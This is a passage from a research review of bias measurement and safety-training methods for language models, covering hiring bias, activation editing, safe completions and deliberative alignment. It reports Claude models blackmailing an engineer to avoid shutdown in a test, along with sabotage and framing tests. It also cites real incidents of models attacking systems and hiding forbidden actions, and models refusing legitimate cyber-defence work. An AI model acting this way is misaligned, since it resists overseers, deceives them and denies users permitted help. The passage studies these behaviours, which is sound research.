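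They looked for the same pattern inside the smaller Llama 3 8B models using activation patching. They saved the model's activations for "black" and "white" in an implicit prompt, then inserted them into a second prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The shift in the model's answer shows which meaning the activations carried. Averaged over the network's layers, their measure is

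$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race}),$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in an answer's probability after the insertion. A positive value means that the activations point to colour, and a negative value that they point to race.

| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", meaning unstated | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", stated to be colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
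| Names that suggest race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model represented the ambiguous words just as it represented colours, while the base model represented both meanings. This supports the proposed explanation but raises doubts about what the implicit test measures. English has many unfavourable uses of "black" that do not refer to people, such as "a black mood", and many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. On a stricter definition, part of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% would be a shift in meaning from race to colour, not an increase in bias. The low figure for names fits this reading.

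To test whether the missing idea of race causes the biased pairings, the researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the aligned 8B model as it processed the implicit prompts. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Random pairing would give 50%, so this removed about 55% of the excess. Copying worked best in early layers and had little effect after layer 18 of 32. The remaining bias suggests that reading "black" as a colour is only part of the cause, or that the copied activations only partly restored the idea of race.

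Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The training set contained 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "white and black" received an answer about race. Training all the layers or only the first 20 reduced biased pairings to about 42%, while training only the later layers reduced them to 58.7%. Agreement with explicit stereotypes also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% with the early layers trained and to 0.5% with all of them trained.

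Many of the training answers discussed discrimination, so this model may have learned more than a second meaning of "black". It also failed to answer some questions whose answer was clear from the text. This happened in 16.8% of responses when the researchers trained all layers and 3.7% when they trained only the early ones, compared with 0.7% before training. Any response without a biased pairing counts as unbiased, so unanswered prompts could partly explain a figure below 50%.

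As in the dialect result, the model shows more bias when the prompt does not clearly mention race. The remedy may not work for dialect, because it relies on two words with a second meaning, whereas a dialect consists of many small features. Sun and colleagues did not test it on dialect.

### Hidden bias or less bias

Two papers from 2026 argue that safety training disguises bias instead of reducing it. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sent about 45,000 prompts to seven models. Their main claim is that models avoid stereotypes when a task is obviously a test of bias and reproduce them when it is not. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in developers' safety training.

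Their own results for the most obvious test contradict this. In the decision task, a model had to choose which of two groups should get a position of authority or a share of resources. In the sentence-completion task, which they class as implicit, it finished a sentence about a member of a group. The last column counts refusals as unbiased and every other prompt as answered.

| Models and task | Refused | Stereotyped answers | Stereotyped share of all prompts |
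|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, decisions | 16.1% | 98.0% | about 82% |
| All seven, sentence completion | 9.7% | 81.5% | about 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, decisions | 22.9% | 100% | about 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, sentence completion | 1.6% | 57.4% | about 56% |

Models stereotyped more on the explicit task, even with refusals counted in their favour. Kumar and colleagues cite the difference between GPT-5.4-mini's two scores as the clearest case of their pattern, but it runs in the opposite direction. A score of exactly 100% over well over a thousand answers also suggests a problem with the labels or the scoring. Another explicit task, which asked which of two sentences was more plausible, fits the claim better, since only 15.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were stereotyped. The two explicit tasks gave nearly opposite results, which supports the more modest conclusion that a bias score depends heavily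 on the task.

The study also provides little evidence about the effects of alignment, because it included no base models. Kumar and colleagues treat xAI's Grok 4.1 as less aligned, mainly because it seldom refused, and attribute the differences between it and the other models to alignment. But Grok was also pretrained differently, which could account for some of those differences.

When a task asked which group fitted a description, models refused more often if the description was insulting than if it was flattering. For race, they refused 13.6% of the time with insulting descriptions and 3.4% with flattering ones. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model might decline to link a low caste with pollution but readily link Brahmins, a high caste, with purity. Refusal training that covers only insults would leave the second stereotype in place, although both express the same hierarchy.

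*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) analyses 450,000 completions of short openings such as "Women can" and "Men can" by OpenAI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Early models produced groups of completions about rape, mostly in response to openings about women, but these had disappeared by GPT-4. Wyer et al. argue that discrimination then took forms that toxicity classifiers cannot detect. In their main example, GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none about women.

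This example has a more ordinary explanation. GPT-5 is a chat model, and in this test it received two words with no instructions. One of its responses to "Men can" lists possible questions, including whether men can get breast cancer, and reads like an attempt to find out what the user wanted. The breast cancer question is a natural one because many people do not know that men can get the disease, and few people would ask it about women.

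In a second set of tests, the researchers told GPT-5 to continue the sentence, and several differences between its completions about men and women shrank. The older models continue text by default, and OpenAI's interfaces allowed different settings for different generations. Comparisons across generations therefore mix changes in bias with changes in how the models respond to an unfinished sentence.

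A small check by human readers also suggests that harm really fell. Wyer and colleagues selected completions that a sexism classifier had flagged and a toxicity classifier had not. Readers agreed that 76.9% of the GPT-2 completions and 69.2% of the GPT-3 completions were demeaning or stereotyped, but only 8.3% of those from GPT-5 and none from GPT-4. The researchers argue that the remaining harm lies in what a model leaves out about a group, which no single completion can reveal. Toxicity classifiers do miss such patterns. But an uneven distribution of topics is not necessarily discrimination, and the study does not measure whether the new differences are as harmful as the old ones.

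The difference in refusal rates between openings about women and men does not depend on a classifier. Without the added instruction, GPT-5 refused 11.5% of the openings about women and 0.6% of those about men, often on the grounds that the answer might be sexist. Wyer and colleagues do not attribute the changes they found to any particular stage of training, because pretraining data, model size and OpenAI's filters changed over the same period.

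### From word associations to decisions

Associations matter most if they lead to unfair treatment, and researchers disagree about how well they predict it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, designed the word-pairing test that Sun and colleagues later adapted. A model assigns each word in a list to one of two names or groups. If the list mixes home words and office words, the score is

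$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{home words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}} - 1.$$

If Julia receives six home words and two office words, and Ben receives one home word and five office words, the bias is $6/8 + 5/6 - 1 \approx 0.58$. The bias is 1 when the words are split entirely along stereotyped lines and 0 when there is no pattern.

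Bai and colleagues found that eight aligned models showed stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 subjects. In a second test, the models wrote profiles of two people and assigned them to two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The researchers report that word associations predicted such decisions better than an older measure based on a model's internal representations of words. However, they designed the decision tasks to match the associations, and each task forced the model to give the two people different roles, which few employers have to do.

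*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports much more bias in GPT-4o's behaviour than in its direct answers. The researchers had the model play characters from different social groups and compared what the characters chose to do. The average gap between groups was 0.549 on a scale where 0 means no difference, compared with 0.083 when the researchers asked about the groups directly. This shows stereotyped portrayal, which matters in fiction and in simulations of the public, but not that GPT-4o would treat real people from these groups differently.

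Results from ordinary tasks weaken the case for relying on association scores. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three longer writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and English exercises. Among seven models, the least biased model on a short test was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance.

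Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used Chilean surnames to measure both status associations and decisions in eight recent models. Some surnames in Chile are common among wealthy families. When asked to estimate a person's background from a surname, seven of the eight models gave these surnames a significantly higher probability of high status than ordinary ones. The largest difference was 62 percentage points, in Gemini 3.6 Flash.

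The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid whose applications differed only in surname. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the results ruled out an effect of an elite surname larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. No model gave elite surnames a large advantage.

The correlation between a model's associations and its decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models the true value could be much higher or lower. In a finer comparison, across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, it was 0.07. Surnames are only one signal, and in the main test each application came with clear evidence and stated scoring rules. A stereotype that a model has learned may have little effect on its decisions when better information is available.

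Dialect may have more influence when a model's task is to judge the writing itself. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) gave 19 models short texts with the same content in African American and standard English, and asked them to label features such as anger and toxicity. Researchers and companies often use models for such labelling. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate matched tweets either one at a time or together, and found stronger bias when the models compared the two dialects directly.

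### Hiring

The largest study of hiring shows that alignment can push decisions in a different direction from the stereotypes. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Each profile stated the candidate's qualifications, gender, race and any disability. They compared ten pairs of base and aligned models to isolate the effect of post-training.

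For each group, the researchers estimated the natural logarithm of the ratio of the group's selection rate to that of otherwise identical candidates outside it. A value of 0.10 means a model selects members of the group about 10.5% more often, since $e^{0.10} \approx 1.105$. The first two columns below show approximate effects derived from the researchers' published changes. The last column comes from earlier experiments in which researchers sent applications to real employers.

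| Candidate | Base models | Aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black, compared with white | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Alignment increased the advantage of women and Black candidates and the disadvantage of disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues describe these changes as increases of 396%, 413% and 152%, which are large partly because the effects in the base models were close to zero. The base models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, and alignment multiplied the weight of every qualification by between three and five. Part of alignment's effect was therefore to make the models respond more to the profiles in general, but this does not explain why the effects differ between groups.

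Training data may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to align Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 40% less often than race. This is a correlation in one model family, and the researchers did not retrain a model on more balanced data.

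These results don't contradict the evidence on dialect, because the profiles stated each candidate's race. A model that has learned to respond favourably to the word "Black" might still mark down an applicant who writes in African American English. None of these hiring experiments tested complete applications written in dialect, so it is unclear how much the bias that Hofmann and colleagues found would affect real hiring. Missing information does seem to matter, since alignment added a penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when a profile gave no work experience.

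Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that small changes to a test can reveal bias that a simpler version misses. They asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview candidates, and always included an instruction to avoid bias. The models showed little bias when given only a résumé and a short task description. When the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

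Models showed racial bias even when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black or mostly white college, so removing names from the résumés would not have been enough to prevent it. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not expose the bias, because they gave neutral reasons.

### Correcting bias inside the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried editing the models' activations. They ran a model on short invented scenarios that differed only in a person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1 that represents race or gender. They then calculated the midpoint between the groups along this direction,

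$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{h}_1 \cdot u + \bar{h}_2 \cdot u\big),$$

where $\bar{h}_1$ and $\bar{h}_2$ are the two averages. As the model reads a résumé, a program changes each activation vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + (b - h \cdot u)\,u.$$

If one group averages 5 along the race direction and the other averages 3, the program sets every value along that direction to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

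The edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's group was their college, although the researchers had found the direction using unrelated scenarios. Scores on the academic test MMLU fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. The method requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it only to open-weight models, but a company could apply it to its own closed model.

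Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by hiding race from the model, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by making race more prominent. These results are compatible because race influenced the models' decisions in the hiring test, whereas in the word-pairing test the model did not interpret "black" as a reference to race and so did not avoid the stereotype. Neither team tried its method on the other's test, and hiding race could make the word-pairing failure worse. A developer would need to check any such edit on both kinds of task.

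A simpler remedy is to ask the model to reconsider. *Could you be wrong* (2025) asked ChatGPT its title question after ChatGPT had produced stereotyped word associations. ChatGPT pointed out the bias, explained how it might have arisen and suggested ways to reduce it. This could help a person checking an answer, but only if they ask. An automated system that screens thousands of applications would need the question built in, and Karvonen and Marks's results give reason to doubt that a prompt would correct the decisions.

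Editing activations has a different weakness, since a developer has to choose the groups in advance. Karvonen and Marks edited only race and gender. The disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found would need its own direction, and hiding disability altogether could also hide a candidate's need for adjustments at work.

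## Training for safe answers and for reasons instead of refusals

Refusal training can also make models refuse to help people who protect others. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) examined 2,390 requests for help from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, but the model refused 12.2% outright, and some of its answers to the rest were of little practical use. It refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading system logs.

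The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", as one that didn't. Campbell concludes that the model reacts to words rather than the request's purpose. The vocabulary may not explain the whole difference, because a request that mentions an exploit may also be for riskier help than one about logs.

Saying that the work was authorised increased refusals. When Campbell's team took refused requests and deleted statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell doesn't explain why the rate was only 21.8% before the deletions, when all the requests had previously been refused, but the model may have answered many of them on a second try. Elsewhere, models refused harmless questions because of a user's supposed occupation. In both cases, an honest description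 of the user made refusal more likely.

A developer can't simply tell the model to believe claims of authorisation, since an attacker can type them too. Campbell recommends conveying authorisation through the surrounding system instead of the prompt. A company could do this with verified accounts. The data contain no requests from attackers, so they do not show how much harmful help a more lenient model would give.

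### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI addresses this problem by training models on whether their answers are safe, with less emphasis on whether the request looks malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of refusal training with two requests to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which began "Tell me how to light". At least one of these responses must be wrong, because the information is equally dangerous in both cases.

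Safe-completion training teaches a model to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests fully. If the details could be dangerous, it gives general information and leaves them out. If it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response $i$ with

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is a score for helpfulness and $s_i$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Separate reward models assign the two scores after reading the request and the final response. A serious violation of OpenAI's rules gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets something in between. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

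Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars that have keyless entry. The user might be a worried owner or a thief. With invented scores, three possible replies compare as follows:

| Reply | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, with equipment and steps | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| General explanation, with advice on protecting the key | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

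The partial answer scores about seven times as high as either the full answer or the refusal. Under refusal training, the best reply would have been the refusal if the developer had classed the request as harmful, and the full answer otherwise.

Because the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, a completely unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. If the reward were their sum, a fully helpful but completely unsafe answer would earn 1, the same as a safe but useless one. But the product still lets a model trade some safety for helpfulness. In the example, the full answer earns $0.95\,s$, where $s$ is its safety score, and this exceeds the partial answer's 0.70 once $s$ rises above about 0.74. If the safety model scored the full answer at 0.8, training would favour it over the partial answer, so the method depends on the safety model scoring dangerous detail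 strictly.

The user's intent still matters to some extent. OpenAI's rules require the model to refuse anyone who clearly states a harmful purpose, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

### Results against refusal-trained models

To isolate the method's effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. One language model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, and other models graded the responses.

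In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for the other two kinds of prompt. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

In the controlled pair, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones. The increase for malicious prompts partly reflects the scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response that teaches the user about safety scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusals. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over responses graded safe, so the two models' averages come from somewhat different sets of prompts.

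Human reviewers confirmed the main result. Yuan and colleagues had three to five reviewers compare each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's rules or the models' names. Where two models' helpfulness figures add up to less than 100%, the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
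| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers still judged about a tenth of the safe-completion models' responses unsafe. On malicious requests about illegal behaviour, the automated grader rated the controlled safe-completion model slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor. That would fit a reward under which a more helpful response can score higher despite a small violation, but they did not test this explanation.

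When the new models failed, their answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the other on these prompts and about half a point more helpful. The controlled pair is a better comparison of the training methods, because GPT-5 Thinking's advantage over o3 could come from its greater general ability.

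Safe completions would only partly solve the cyber defenders' problem, because judging the safety of an answer does not show which users can be trusted with dangerous details. GPT-5 declined to give the pyrotechnic calculations and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed technician might find this more useful than a bare refusal but would still lack the numbers. A student whose server is under attack needs exact commands, and a general overview might count as unhelpful in Campbell's data.

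*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to make refusals more useful by steering a model's activations so that it still declines unsafe requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Teaching a model the safety rules

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Older methods used written rules only to decide which responses to reward, so the model never saw the rules and had to infer them from many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason models both comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Another is that they had to answer immediately, even in difficult cases.

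Training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, a program puts the relevant rules in the prompt. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the rules, and then an answer. A second model that can read the rules filters out bad examples.
3. The program deletes the rules from the prompts, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model on what remains.
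4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, using scores from a reward model that can read the rules.

In the second and third steps, the rules $R$ appear when the model writes the examples but not when it learns from them. For a request $x$, with reasoning $c$ and answer $y$,

$$(c, y) \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid R, x), \qquad \text{then minimise } -\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x).$$

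To be likely to produce the reasoning without seeing the rules, the model has to learn what they contain. The method doesn't need people to write answers, so a developer who changes a rule can have the model generate new examples.

OpenAI's main example is a request written in a simple letter-substitution code and sent to o1, its first reasoning model. The user wanted an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and considered the rule against helping people break the law. It then refused.

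In 2024, o1 resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also did well at answering harmless requests that sound alarming. Refusal training often improves one of these and worsens the other. But o1 reasoned before answering and GPT-4o did not, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from learning the rules.

Later work outside OpenAI suggests the method can work with little data. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote rules for eight categories of harm, based partly on AI companies' published policies, and had DeepSeek-R1 reason over them to produce training examples. Fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 of these examples improved their safety by an average of 40% on four tests and lowered their reasoning scores by an average of 1.1%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced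 both harmful responses and false refusals.

The pyrotechnics example shows a limit of deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train o3. In its published reasoning, o3 discussed the rule on weapons at length for the request it refused, but treated the request it answered as a technical calculation and mentioned no rule. Knowing the rules does not help if the model fails to notice that one applies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, much as research on shallow refusals would suggest.

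### Training on reasons instead of test cases

Anthropic faced a different failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. The model worked as a company's email agent and learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tool use. The leading models that refused harmful tasks in chat but carried them out with a robot may have had a similar gap.

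The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases that resembled the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept only responses in which Claude behaved well. For a second version, they added an instruction to the prompt when generating the responses, such as telling Claude to think carefully about its role and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, as OpenAI did with its rules. Claude behaved well in both sets of responses, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the second.

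In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and asked the AI for advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The table shows how often the models misbehaved on average across three tests, which gave them opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Training tokens | Misbehaviour |
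|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases like the test, with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct reduced misbehaviour by only a third, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Training on examples that included reasons reduced it much further. Training on advice to users took one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like examples and worked just as well, even though the model had to apply the advice to its own conduct in a different setting.

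To make the advice data, Claude drafted a user's question and an answer, then rewrote the answer to match the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When the model was trained on answers without this rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The quality of the reasoning in the answers therefore seems to have mattered more than the subject of the conversations.

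Kutasov and colleagues then ran a separate automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had also trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on cases like the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. Training on a test can thus hide a fault from developers without removing its cause.

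The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Few of these concerned blackmail, but together they lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. A simpler change, adding descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests, also helped a little. Models trained on these exercises improved faster on the misbehaviour tests, perhaps because the training looked less like plain chat.

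These experiments measured what Claude does when it can act on its own, not whether the same training reduces false refusals or helps a model resist attempts to obtain weapons information.

### How far the training carries over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from an attempt to extend Tice and colleagues' finding that invented documents about well-behaved AI reduce misaligned choices. OpenAI added such documents between pretraining and post-training. Documents about misbehaving AI made the model worse on tests that resembled those documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and tool use, models trained on good examples scored about the same as models trained on bad ones.

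OpenAI calls these results early and thinks other versions of the method may work better. The documents could partly explain the difference from Anthropic's results, since Kutasov and colleagues used material about Claude's character and stories that describe an AI's reasons for its decisions. The models and tests also differed, and neither company has repeated the other's experiment.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and Anthropic had been using that paper's methods in every commercial model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey mentions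 incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had also published case studies in July 2026 of leading models from several companies that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

Both assessments can be right. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on reasons carries over better than training on test cases. But they used a limited set of tests and warned that Claude might still act harmfully in situations the tests do not cover. Lindsey's assessment and the incidents suggest that many such situations remain.

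Lindsey raises another concern that affects deliberative alignment in particular. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, developers will find it harder to check whether a model has applied a rule or only mentioned it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

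OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave, has similarly moved from specific instructions towards reasons. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions give no answer. The company kept firm safety boundaries but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

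The practical effect may be small so far. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully follow the new version and that the company is looking for ways to train its principles into their behaviour.

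### No direct test of unequal behaviour

None of the experiments described here tests whether these methods make a model treat groups of people more equally. Yuan and colleagues break down their results by the user's intent and the type of harm, but not by who is asking. They report that safe-completion training made responses to malicious prompts about hate safer, but not whether it protected all targets equally. OpenAI's 2024 results for deliberative alignment and Kutasov and colleagues' main results also include no comparison between groups.

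OpenAI's safe-completion training did not eliminate unequal refusals in GPT-5, which refused far more openings about women than about men in Wyer and colleagues' test. This evidence is limited and indirect. The test included no matching refusal-trained model, so it cannot show whether the method made the difference larger or smaller.

Safe completions could also make unequal treatment harder to notice. Suppose two groups of users each ask 100 dual-use questions that deserve a full answer. The model gives the first group 80 full answers and 20 general overviews, and the second group 50 of each. An audit that counts refusals would find no difference, because the model refused no questions from either group. If a full answer scores 4 for helpfulness and an overview 3, the first group's average is 3.8 and the second's is 3.5. An audit would have to grade every answer to find this gap, and the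 grader would have to treat both groups alike.

Teaching a model to reason about fairness might help, but a developer could not treat its stated reasons as proof of fair decisions, since the models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests gave neutral reasons for biased ones. The new Model Spec also tells models to use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants. This could help a cyber defender whose earlier messages make the purpose clear, but it could also make answers depend more on a user's apparent education or background, as Claude 3 Opus's answers did.

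Researchers could run a direct test with existing methods. They could take Yuan and colleagues' controlled pair of models, add Poole-Dayan and colleagues' user biographies to the same dual-use questions, and compare both refusals and the helpfulness of the answers.
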